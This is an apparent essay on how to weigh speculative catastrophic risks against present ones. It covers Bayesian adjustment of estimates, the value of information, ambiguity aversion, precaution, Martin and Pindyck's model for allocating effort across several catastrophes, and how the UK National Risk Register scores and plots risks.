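*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) is the most thorough reply to Karnofsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and so had an interest in the answer, paid for it. The paper makes two main objections. One is that shrinking can count the same doubts twice. If experts have already lowered their figure for B because it seemed too high, a planner who lowers it again lowers it too far.

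His more important objection is to the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. In Karnofsky's example, a true value of 10 starts out about 10²² times less likely than a value of zero. Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's sequel, pointed out that such a prior fails when applied to the past. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Someone who held a normal prior could never accept this, because fraud or error would always seem more likely than a charity that far above average.

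The table shows how much difference thin tails make when the estimate is 10. It compares Karnofsky's normal prior with a thick-tailed prior that has the same average and spread (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Typical error of the estimate | Final estimate, normal prior | Final estimate, thick-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

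Karnofsky's critics were right about claims with solid support because, as Shulman said, the normal prior is badly misleading when the evidence is good. But Karnofsky was right about back-of-the-envelope claims, because the thickness of the prior's tails hardly matters when the error is as large as the estimate. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 makes a true value of 10 only about 1.65 times as likely, relative to zero, as it was before, which is too little to change anyone's mind. The final estimate would still fall as the claim grows unless the prior's tails were so thick that it had no definite average.

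Kaas argued that work on existential risk could be worth funding even for donors who are very sceptical of its estimated benefits. He cited a talk's estimate that research on AI risk saves about eight lives per dollar, or roughly 10 cents a life, compared with about $1,000 a life for international aid. If the research saves either that many lives or none, aid is the better buy only when the chance that the estimate is right is below one in 10,000. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the research does harm, which Kaas agreed a donor would have to check. If harm were nearly as likely as benefit, most of the advantage would disappear.

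He also tried a prior under which one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. To be worth as much as a charity proven to be in the first group, a risk charity must have about a 1% chance of being in the second, which is 10,000 times its prior chance. Kaas thought this less demanding than it sounds, because most of the million are local charities that clearly aren't ways to save the world. Those are easy to exclude, but it is much harder to tell a project that reduces a speculative risk from one that only appears to, because there are no results to go by.

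Kaas and Karnofsky disagreed less than the title of Kaas's reply suggests. Kaas accepted in a comment that Karnofsky had never claimed to refute the case for existential-risk charity in general, only the argument that any chance of success, however small, is enough. Karnofsky later ran a foundation that took large risks in its grants.

### When weak evidence is a reason to spend

Karnofsky's argument is about how to work out the expected value of an option. In *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell asked how to choose between two options with the same expected value when one has much less evidence behind it. She argued that it is often better to invest in the option with less evidence, although most people would choose the well-tested one.

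Her argument uses the resilience of a probability, which is how little someone expects an estimate to move when new evidence arrives. A person who knows nothing about a coin should give heads a 50% chance, and so should a person who has seen it land heads in half of a million flips. If the next five flips all come up heads, the second person will still say 50%. The first person should now say 86%, if they began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. New evidence is therefore worth more to someone whose estimate might change.

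In Askell's example, a doctor can't tell two diseases apart. Drug A cures only one of them and Drug B only the other. A cure gives the patient ten more years of life, so either drug has an expected benefit of five years. Years of trials support these figures. Drug C is new and works equally well on both diseases, but it gives either two years or ten, with even odds, so its expected benefit is six years. Each treatment costs $100.

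On these figures, the doctor should prescribe Drug C. Suppose $5,000 would pay for a trial that settles how good it is. The doctor will keep prescribing Drug C if it gives ten years, but will switch to A or B if it gives two, and each later patient will then gain three years. The chance of a switch is 50%, so the trial is worth an expected 1.5 years per future patient. Spending the $5,000 on Drug C instead would treat 50 people and give them an expected 300 years in total. The trial is therefore the better use of the money if there will be more than 200 future patients. (The figure in the talk is 2,000, but the talk's other numbers give 200.) A new trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing, because doctors already know how well they work.

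The answer depends on how accurate the trial is. If its result is correct only 70% of the time, a bad result lowers the expected benefit of Drug C to 4.4 years. Switching then gains only 0.6 years, so the trial is worth running only if there are more than 1,000 future patients. If the result is correct less than 62.5% of the time, the trial is worthless, because no result would change what the doctor prescribes.

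Askell gave three conditions for exploring: the uncertainty must be large, resolving it must bring large benefits, and finding out must take few resources. Threat B easily meets the first two. The main difficulty in applying her argument to speculative threats like this one is that no trial can show whether a defence works, and waiting for the event would defeat the purpose. Research can help only if it examines something people can observe beforehand, such as whether anyone could build the feared weapon, or whether a filter removes a test virus from the air. The argument also fails when the danger is very close. As Askell put it, nobody should stop to gather information while a car is coming towards them.

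She added another qualification. According to the abstract of Askell (2019), *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, a person with a sceptical prior may think that no intervention is much better than doing nothing until substantial evidence supports it. In that case, well-tested and untested options will rarely start out equal. If Karnofsky's adjustment ranks work on B far below work on A, the value of learning has to make up the whole difference.

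### Ambiguity aversion and robust choice

Both Karnofsky and Askell assume that a planner should act on a single expected value. Others think that when probabilities are only guesses, a planner may reasonably use another rule. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they are given. No single probability for the unknown urn fits that preference, since red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance. Economists call the preference ambiguity aversion, and many defend it as reasonable. In a formal version that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the decision-maker keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range.

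To see how the rule would rank A and B once both are possible, suppose a planner can afford to halve one of them.

| B's true yearly chance | Lives saved a year by halving A | Lives saved a year by halving B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 50 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,000 |

A planner who wants to be sure of achieving something will compare the fewest lives each option could save and choose A, which would save at least 50, against 5 for B. A planner who worries about the total death toll will look at the bottom row and choose B, because halving B leaves 5,100 deaths a year, while halving A leaves 10,050. Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour either present or speculative threats, depending on whether the planner fears wasted effort or catastrophe.

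A more serious objection is that the rule gives all the weight to one end of the range, which is usually the figure with the least support. If one more expert put B's chance at 1%, the worst-case death toll would rise tenfold, even if everybody else thought that expert was wrong. Excluding the expert would solve the problem, but it would require judging how likely the expert is to be right, which the rule was meant to avoid.

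Planners who deal with floods, water supplies and climate change often use a less extreme method. They test each option against many possible futures and choose one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the best option under one forecast. This approach, which analysts at RAND helped develop, is called robust decision-making under deep uncertainty. It suits problems where a plan can change as information comes in. It can also expose weaknesses, such as a flood barrier that fails completely if the sea rises slightly more than expected.

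The method still requires judgements about likelihood, because someone has to decide which futures to test and what counts as acceptable. A planner who insists on saving at least 40 lives a year in every row of the table will choose A. A planner who wants to limit regret, the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved, will choose B. Choosing A could save as many as 4,950 fewer lives a year than the best option, while choosing B could save at most 45 fewer. Both planners can fairly call their choice robust. Adding a row in which B is impossible, or one in which it is ten times as likely, would change the comparison.

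### The precautionary principle

Precaution changes the standard of proof. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rebuts one bad argument for inaction, so B stays on the list. Stronger versions of precaution would require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe.

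The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which is that precautions carry risks of their own. Closing nuclear power stations removes the chance of a meltdown but may mean burning more coal. Delaying a new vaccine avoids unknown side effects but leaves people exposed to the disease. If nobody may take a step that could do serious harm, neither the technology nor a ban on it is permissible. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by noticing the risks on only one side.

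The Rio version avoids this problem, but it covers only cost-effective measures, so somebody has to estimate the benefit of acting, which is hard when the evidence is poor. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner proposed a compromise that would let planners concentrate on the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and that outcome is a realistic possibility. These conditions would block many abuses of the principle. But deciding whether an outcome is a realistic possibility requires a judgement of likelihood, and for speculative threats that judgement is usually what people disagree about. The same disagreement returned in arguments over how much evidence should come before laws on AI.

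### Acting on tiny probabilities

A final objection to following expected value is that extremely unlikely outcomes can determine every decision. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However sceptical the victim is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

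Karnofsky used his formula to explain why nobody should pay the mugger. The error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, so the claim counts for less when the mugger names a bigger number. He added in his 2014 paper that he would happily pay $1 for a reliable chance, however tiny, of saving an astronomical number of lives. He objected to tiny probabilities that somebody had made up. Kaas replied that a prior that excludes the mugger must come from some view of how the world works, and that people can't choose one merely because they like its consequences.

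Other philosophers would change the decision rule. One proposal is to cap how much any outcome can matter, but near the cap a planner would hardly care whether a disaster killed one billion people or eight billion. A simpler proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, as most people do when they cross a road.

The strongest objection to a threshold is that the size of a probability depends on how someone divides the risk. At the central guess, B's chance is 1 in 10,000 in any year and about 1 in 120,000 in any month. A planner who ignores everything below 1 in 100,000 would prepare for B when planning by the year but ignore it when planning by the month. The same problem arises when many people share the work. If a million donors could together prevent a catastrophe, and each ignores a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, nobody will give. Kaas pointed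 out that political campaigns and medical research also depend on contributions that individually will almost certainly change nothing, and few people regard those as a form of mugging.

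## Why a set of threats cannot be chosen one at a time

A planner can't set a budget from the ranking alone, even after deciding how far to trust the guesses about threat B and how much its delay should count. The benefit of spending another pound on a threat depends on how much has already been spent on it, and sometimes on what happens to the other threats.

### Dividing a budget between two threats

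Suppose that B has become possible, that the central guess about it is right, and that each £1 million a year spent on a threat halves the deaths it would still cause. B starts at 1,000 expected deaths a year and A at 100.

| Money spent on the threat | Extra lives saved a year, A | Extra lives saved a year, B |
|---|---|---|
| First £1 million | 50 | 500 |
| Second | 25 | 250 |
| Third | 12.5 | 125 |
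| Fourth | 6.3 | 62.5 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| Sixth | 1.6 | 15.6 |

A planner with £7 million does best by spending £5 million on B and £2 million on A, which saves about 1,044 lives a year. Spending it all on B, because B ranks first, would save 992. The best split isn't proportional to the size of the threats either, since B is ten times as deadly as A but gets only two and a half times as much money. In general, a planner should move money between threats until the last pound spent on each does the same amount of good. Here the last million spent on B saves 31 lives and the last million spent on A saves 25, which is as close as the two can get when money is divided in whole millions.

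*What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons to expect diminishing returns: competent funders buy the cheapest reductions in risk first, and no probability can fall below zero. The start of a programme can be an exception, since a half-built vaccine factory, for example, produces no vaccine.

In this example, somebody could fill in each column of the table without looking at the other. That is not possible when the threats are large enough to change how rich everybody is, or when they share remedies or causes.

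### Two catastrophes that both pass the test

Economists usually approve a project if its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this test can pick the wrong set of projects when applied to large catastrophes one at a time.

In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to strike at the same future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare is minus one divided by consumption, added up over the two dates, so a loss hurts more when people are poorer.

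| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

When society faces two catastrophes, it would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either one. Each project costs 35%, so each passes the usual cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has averted one catastrophe, people can expect to be richer later, so averting the other is worth only 33%, and doing both projects leaves people worse off than doing one. Economists call the danger from other catastrophes background risk. In this model, it makes people poorer on average, which makes any further loss harder to bear and so raises the value of preventing it.

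### The decision rule

In the full model, catastrophes of several types strike at random, can recur, and permanently reduce consumption. For each type, *τ* is the share of consumption that society would have to give up for ever to eliminate it, and *w* is the largest share that society would be willing to give up while the other types remain. The number *η* does the same job as *μ* in the British Treasury's discount formula, measuring how quickly extra consumption loses value. Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit and the cost into units of welfare:

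*B* = 1 / (1 − *w*)^(*η* − 1) − 1

*K* = 1 / (1 − *τ*)^(*η* − 1) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score on

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Averting nothing scores 1. Because benefits add up while costs multiply, each catastrophe added to the set raises the benefit-cost ratio that the next must exceed. A catastrophe is worth adding only if its *B*/*K* exceeds 1 plus the total *B* of those already in the set.

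One of their examples has three catastrophes, with *η* set to 2. Averting the large one is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, so *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5. Averting either of the two smaller ones is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
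| The large one | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 2.6 / 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 / 1.56 | 1.41 |

A planner who could avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. But the best set leaves it out, so a planner who starts with it and works down the list will miss that set. They will add one smaller catastrophe, find that adding the other makes things worse, and stop at 1.39.

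Ranking by *B*/*K* would have found the best set here, but it can fail too. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, one catastrophe has a *B* of 8 and a *K* of 0.4, for a ratio of 20, and a second has a *B* of 36 and a *K* of 4, for a ratio of 9. Averting only the second scores 7.4 despite its lower ratio, while averting only the first, or both, scores 6.4. In general the planner has to compare every possible set, and there are 128 sets for seven threats.

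Small catastrophes also interact if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a great many, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Society should avert only 17 of them if *η* is 2, and only six if *η* is 4.

### Seven catastrophes, with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real threats, counting deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption. All seven pass the ordinary test at both values of *η*, but society should not avert all seven in either case.

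| Catastrophe | Average gap between events | Average loss per event | Cost of averting, share of consumption | Avert if *η* = 2? | Avert if *η* = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 6% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
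| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | No | No |

At the lower *η*, averting climate catastrophe and averting bioterrorism are worth almost the same, 4.8% and 4.7% of consumption. At the higher *η*, they are worth 18% and 7.9%, because a severe loss then weighs much more than several mild ones. So the choice between a rare, severe threat and a frequent, milder one can depend on *η*, which describes attitudes to loss, even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Martin and Pindyck call their estimates speculative. They had plenty of data for floods, storms and earthquakes, but relied on a few writers' judgements for terrorism.

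The interaction also depends on the model's assumptions. It disappears when *η* is 1, the value behind the British Treasury's old 3.5% rate, or when both the catastrophes and the cost of averting them slow economic growth instead of lowering the level of consumption. Even with all seven threats included, the threshold for *B*/*K* cannot rise above about 1.5 when *η* is 2, or 5.4 when it is 4, so a measure whose benefit is fifty times its cost belongs in the set in either case.

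Martin and Pindyck's result matters most to governments weighing policies that cost whole percentage points of national income. Much spending on speculative threats is far smaller. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. A foundation dividing its grants can usually ignore the result and compare what the next pound would achieve against each threat.

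### When catastrophes kill

Some disasters, such as major pandemics, kill many people but leave the survivors about as well off as before. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), Martin and Pindyck estimated that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics. A good part of that figure came from the background risk of economic collapse, so a planner who studied pandemics alone would have set it too low. In *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, Tsur and Zemel assumed that protective efforts build up gradually, and found that other threats can either raise or lower the benefit of averting one.

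Other threats lower the benefit of reducing any one extinction threat, because saving humanity from one achieves little if another then destroys it. Humanity's chance of surviving several independent threats is the product of its chances of surviving each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two threats that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance by five points, to 9%, makes the overall chance 3.6%. Raising the second by forty points, to 80%, makes it only 3.2%.

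The effect is much weaker when survival is likely. If the chances of surviving the two threats are 90% and 99%, a percentage point gained on the more dangerous threat is worth only 10% more than one gained on the other, so adding up the reductions in risk gives nearly the right answer.

### Measures that serve several threats

A planner who assesses each threat separately can reject a measure that is worth funding. Suppose the planner funds whatever saves at least 50 lives a year per £1 million. A food reserve costing £1 million a year would save an expected 30 lives a year by feeding people after a huge volcanic eruption, 25 after a nuclear war and 20 when a pandemic stops trade. The reserve falls short for each threat alone, but it saves 75 lives a year in total and easily passes. The planner can add the figures if the disasters rarely coincide, since the same food cannot be used for two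 of them.

Martin and Pindyck's rule treats threats with a common remedy as one catastrophe, adding the benefits and counting the cost once. In their figures for *η* = 4, bioterrorism isn't worth averting by itself, but a single programme that stopped both nuclear and biological terrorism at a cost of 3% of consumption would have a *B*/*K* of about 9, above the threshold of 4.2.

Shared measures are particularly useful when the evidence is poor, because their value doesn't depend on any single guess. A surveillance network that detects unusual illness can justify most of its cost by catching ordinary outbreaks. It will also detect an engineered pathogen, and nobody has to agree on how likely one is. British planners similarly prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

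*No Place to Hide*, a review of research on seven kinds of global catastrophe, from pandemics to large cyberattacks, found several features that help places withstand many of them. They include self-sufficiency in food, good government, geographic isolation and systems with no single point of failure. It found no place that was resilient to everything and warned that these features can conflict. For instance, a country that grows all its own food is safer when trade stops but may have nobody to buy from if its harvest fails.

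General measures such as food reserves and hospitals reduce the harm once a disaster has begun, but preventing one often takes a specific measure, such as securing nuclear material. If prevention succeeds, the reserves are worth less, so a planner who counts the same lives as saved by both will overspend.

### Threats that worsen one another

*Compound existential risk* uses the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, to illustrate how separate events can combine. Flights had been diverted to the airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

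Some global threats matter mainly because of their effect on other threats. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster agency, drew on a survey of experts to identify ten hazards, from a list of 302, that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It then added climate change and AI as processes that could create or amplify other hazards.

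Suppose a global harvest failure has a 10% chance of happening in a decade and would kill a million people. A major war would kill 50 million, and its chance is 2% in a normal decade but 6% after a harvest failure. The harvest failure directly causes 100,000 expected deaths. Because it would also raise the chance of war by four percentage points, it adds another 200,000. Preventing it is therefore worth three times as much as its direct deaths alone would imply.

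If diplomats made war impossible, the value of preventing the harvest failure would fall back to 100,000. Correcting the harvest failure's entry to 300,000 and listing it beside the war's 1.2 million would also count 200,000 expected deaths twice, because the war's total already includes those that follow a harvest failure.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* describes combinations of lesser catastrophes that could together cause extinction although none would alone. If a combination consists of two independent events, halving the chance of either halves the chance that both occur, so the planner can work on whichever is cheaper to prevent. Once one is eliminated, eliminating the other does not further reduce the danger from the combination.

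### When a portfolio spreads effort too thinly

Reasoning about portfolios often favours concentrating funds, though an organisation can use it as an excuse to fund a little of everything and avoid arguments. In the example with A and B, the first £4 million should all go to B. A planner with £2 million would save 750 lives a year by giving it all to B, but only 550 by dividing it equally.

How widely to spread a budget across threats depends on how quickly the returns to spending on each one fall. Martin and Pindyck modelled planners who could reduce a threat partially. When they assumed that later reductions cost no more than earlier ones, the best plan was nearly always to eliminate some threats, ignore others and partly reduce at most one. When they assumed that reductions start out almost free and become extremely expensive, the best plan put some effort into every threat. Fixed costs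 favour concentration, because splitting a budget among many programmes can leave each one too small to work.

Diversification can also stop making sense when one risk is much larger than the others. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* describes a hypothetical case in which one extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next largest is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest risk by a tenth would reduce total risk far more than halving all the others. The gap is smaller in Toby Ord's estimates of real risks, but by his figures, cutting this century's total existential risk by 1% would still reduce risk about 17 times as much as eliminating every natural risk. These comparisons leave out cost, though a remedy for one of the small risks would have to be extraordinarily cheap to compete.

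Investors spread their money to avoid ruin, but a funder trying to save as many lives as possible on average doesn't have that reason. Some foundations spread theirs because they divide it between moral outlooks. A small funder should also consider what everyone else is spending. If the world already puts £4 million a year into B and nothing into A, the next million should go to A, and a funder that gives all its money to A may be improving the world's portfolio even though its own is unbalanced.

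Existing benefit-cost studies offer limited help in dividing a budget among threats. According to the 2025 analysis, most models treat hazards as independent and most studies examine a single risk. The analysis calculates the benefit of halving all risks of human origin together, which helps determine the size of the total budget but not how to divide it. It also cites estimates that pandemic risk costs Australia about $4.45 billion and the risk of nuclear war about $3.58 billion. Because these figures are so close, the better investment depends almost entirely on how much the next million dollars would reduce each risk.

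## What national risk assessments include and leave out

Governments have to plan for emergencies even when no one has worked out what an extra million pounds would achieve. Many carry out a national risk assessment, a structured comparison of the emergencies that could strike the country, and publish a version of it as a risk register. The UK Government published its latest register in July 2026, based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The US government has taken a different approach to the largest threats.

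### How a risk enters the British register

Officials first ask experts inside and outside government what could go wrong on a national scale. They assign each accepted risk to a lead department, usually the one that deals with the subject every day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), that department estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. Independently chaired panels of scientific and technical experts then review the estimates.

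The department assesses each risk using a specific reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, it is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill.

The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the aim as to cover a representative range of risks, rather than every danger, so that planners can prepare for common consequences whatever the cause. For example, a hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a cyber attack has cut off the power.

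The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once within two years for malicious threats, or within five years for everything else. It uses records, models and expert judgement for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, it weighs the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then converts the result into a percentage.

It scores impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order. These scores combine into one number from 1 to 5. The table shows both scales. Its examples for deaths and costs come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

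| Score | Likelihood within the window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two scores place the risk on a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood increasing from left to right and impact from bottom to top. Readers naturally look first at the top right, where both are highest.

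### What the 2026 edition contains

The 2026 register covers 95 risks, made up of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. No entry combines a catastrophic impact with a likelihood above 25%. According to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, the two most severe entries are a pandemic and a failure of the water supply. Both would be catastrophic and have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. A terrorist attack in a publicly accessible place is more likely, at over 25% within two years, but its impact is one level lower. A national power failure would be catastrophic but is less likely than a pandemic.

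The UK Government gave a water failure the lowest impact score in the January 2025 edition of its national risk assessment and the highest score eighteen months later. It attributed the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. If the score for a service as familiar as tap water can be four levels out, scores for events that no country has experienced may be at least as unreliable.

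The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The Cabinet Office removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less, and revised the power-failure entry after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from such events is sensible, but it also makes a threat more likely to be listed after something similar has happened somewhere.

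### Where threats A and B would go

Threat A has a 10% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. It has a 41% chance of striking at least once in five years, so it gets the highest likelihood score. The upper limit of the fourth impact band is 1,000 deaths, so the threat belongs one square below the top right-hand corner.

Threat B has no place on the matrix today because it cannot occur for ten years. Once it becomes possible, the central guess is that it has a 0.05% chance of occurring over five years. It would then go in the top left-hand corner, with the lowest likelihood score and the highest impact score. It would get that impact score even though departments count mainly the harm within Britain. If B's ten million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 85,000 would be in Britain, far above the threshold of 1,000.

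By the experts' central guess, B would cause ten times as many deaths a year as A. But B is only one row above A on the matrix and four columns to its left, so most readers would think A is the bigger problem. The experts' lowest guess is a hundred times smaller than their central one, yet it would put B in the same square.

### How the time window has changed

According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, officials in 2019 accepted a risk only if it could plausibly occur within two years, and then estimated its chance of occurring within one. The 2020 register also used one-year likelihoods. In the 2022 assessment, whose public version was the 2023 register, the government lengthened the likelihood window to five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious threats. It has kept those windows since.

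The five likelihood bands did not change when the assessment window grew from one year to five. Each band starts at five times the probability of the one below, and a rare event is about five times as likely to happen in five years as in one. The longer window would therefore move most rare hazards up one band even if the danger had stayed the same.

| Threat, once possible | Score over one year | Score over two years | Score over five years |
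|---|---|---|---|
| A (10% a year) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B, lowest guess (0.0001%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, central guess (0.01%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, highest guess (0.1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Assessing malicious risks over two years and other risks over five has a similar effect within a single edition. An attack with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance over two years and scores 3, while an accident with the same yearly chance has nearly a 10% chance over five years and scores 4. Malicious threats change too quickly for a confident five-year forecast, but officials could still convert both kinds of estimate to a yearly rate before plotting them side by side.

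The right time window depends on how planners will use the assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a short window leaves too little time to build major defences and discourages people from thinking about the future. It also warned that with a long window, nobody may feel responsible for acting on a threat that is decades away. Five years is long enough to train staff and fill a stockpile, but short for inventing a new class of medicine. A five-year window still excludes B.

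### What a matrix hides

A matrix that fits 95 risks on one page needs scales that rise in multiples because the risks vary so widely. As a result, risks in the same square can still differ greatly. Among risks with a 5–25% likelihood and 201–1,000 deaths, the expected toll over the assessment period ranges from about 10 deaths to 250.

The top row has no upper limit, so a matrix that can distinguish a bad flood from a minor one treats a large industrial accident and the end of civilisation as equally severe. In 2023 officials assumed that 2.5% of the people who fell ill in a pandemic would die. If half the population fell ill, about 850,000 people in Britain would die, but a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths.

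A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one risk has a 4.9% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 5.1% chance of killing 201. The first has an expected toll of 49 deaths and the second about 10, but the second ranks higher because it has a higher likelihood score and the same impact score. Scores also depend on how a department divides up a risk. A flood scenario with a 6% chance scores 4 for likelihood, but three regional versions with a 2% chance each would all score 3. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly said of the 2019 method that a single scenario can hide the total danger from all the other forms a risk might take.

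Combining different kinds of harm requires a judgement about how they compare. Few readers will notice that the scales in the 2020 version gave deaths more weight, relative to money, in large disasters than in small ones. The lowest impact band ended at eight deaths or £10 million, which equates each death with about £1.3 million. The fourth band ended at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which equates each death with £10 million. Officials called these figures indicative and were probably not trying to value lives.

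The main matrix, which is what most people will look at, doesn't show how good the evidence is. The government rates its confidence in each score, but it shows the uncertainty on each risk's own page, as lines around a dot. On the matrix, a flood estimate based on long records looks as reliable as a guess about an attack that has never happened. For some sensitive risks, the dot is an average of several secret scenarios, which may differ widely.

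Using a reasonable worst case excludes some danger before anyone scores it. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 850,000 people in Britain has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, and one that would kill 20 million has a 1% chance. If officials exclude the second as too extreme, they will plan for 85,000 expected deaths and leave out 200,000. These invented numbers exaggerate the effect, but the problem is real because a few extreme events can cause most disaster deaths. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks, give Covid-19 as an example. By the official count, which is probably too low, it caused 95% of disaster deaths this century up to early 2023.

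### Why AI and climate change are on another list

The British register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. It includes heatwaves and floods but not climate change, because climate change is a chronic risk that does its damage over many years. The government included some chronic risks in the 2020 edition but later removed them. In July 2025 it published the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 of them, including climate change, the effects of AI, biodiversity loss, an ageing population and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

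The UK Government explained that estimates of likelihood and impact work poorly for continuous problems that affect many systems at once. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether climate change will happen in the next five years. For each chronic risk, officials instead reviewed the research, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risk might affect others. They suggest that organisations similarly combine several risks into a scenario and trace its consequences over twenty years or more.

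This method can reveal connections that a matrix would miss. But it produces no scores, so readers cannot use the two documents to compare AI with flooding, or even with climate change. To link the lists, the government now requires departments to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. For instance, AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

A chronic risk can be both current and well documented. The government's 2023 methodology put deaths from drug-resistant infections in Britain at 7,600 a year, 76 times the expected toll of threat A. The matrix excludes these infections because they kill people steadily instead of all at once.

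AI fits the division less well. Its entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis covers gradual problems such as job losses, biased decisions and disinformation. It also covers the possibility that advanced systems might help someone design a biological weapon. An attack with such a weapon would be sudden, and an accident in which people lost control of an AI system might be too. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that they were in a separate AI risk register kept by the technology department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

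Officials have considered a sudden AI disaster, but in a document with a different purpose. A local emergency planner who works from the national register will learn that AI makes some familiar attacks more likely, but won't find a sudden AI disaster to plan for. Nobody knows what such a disaster would look like, and a vague scenario is hard to rehearse, which is an argument for keeping it off the register. But the register does include an unknown pathogen, and officials gave planners something to work with by assigning it a transmission route, an infection rate and a likelihood.

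### What critics asked for and what the government changed

The most detailed review came from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office asked in January 2021 to examine the 2019 method. The Academy made 13 recommendations, including assessing chronic risks separately, using several scenarios for each risk, involving more outside experts, and updating the assessment whenever a risk changed instead of every two years. The Academy later reported that officials had adopted many of the recommendations for the next assessment.

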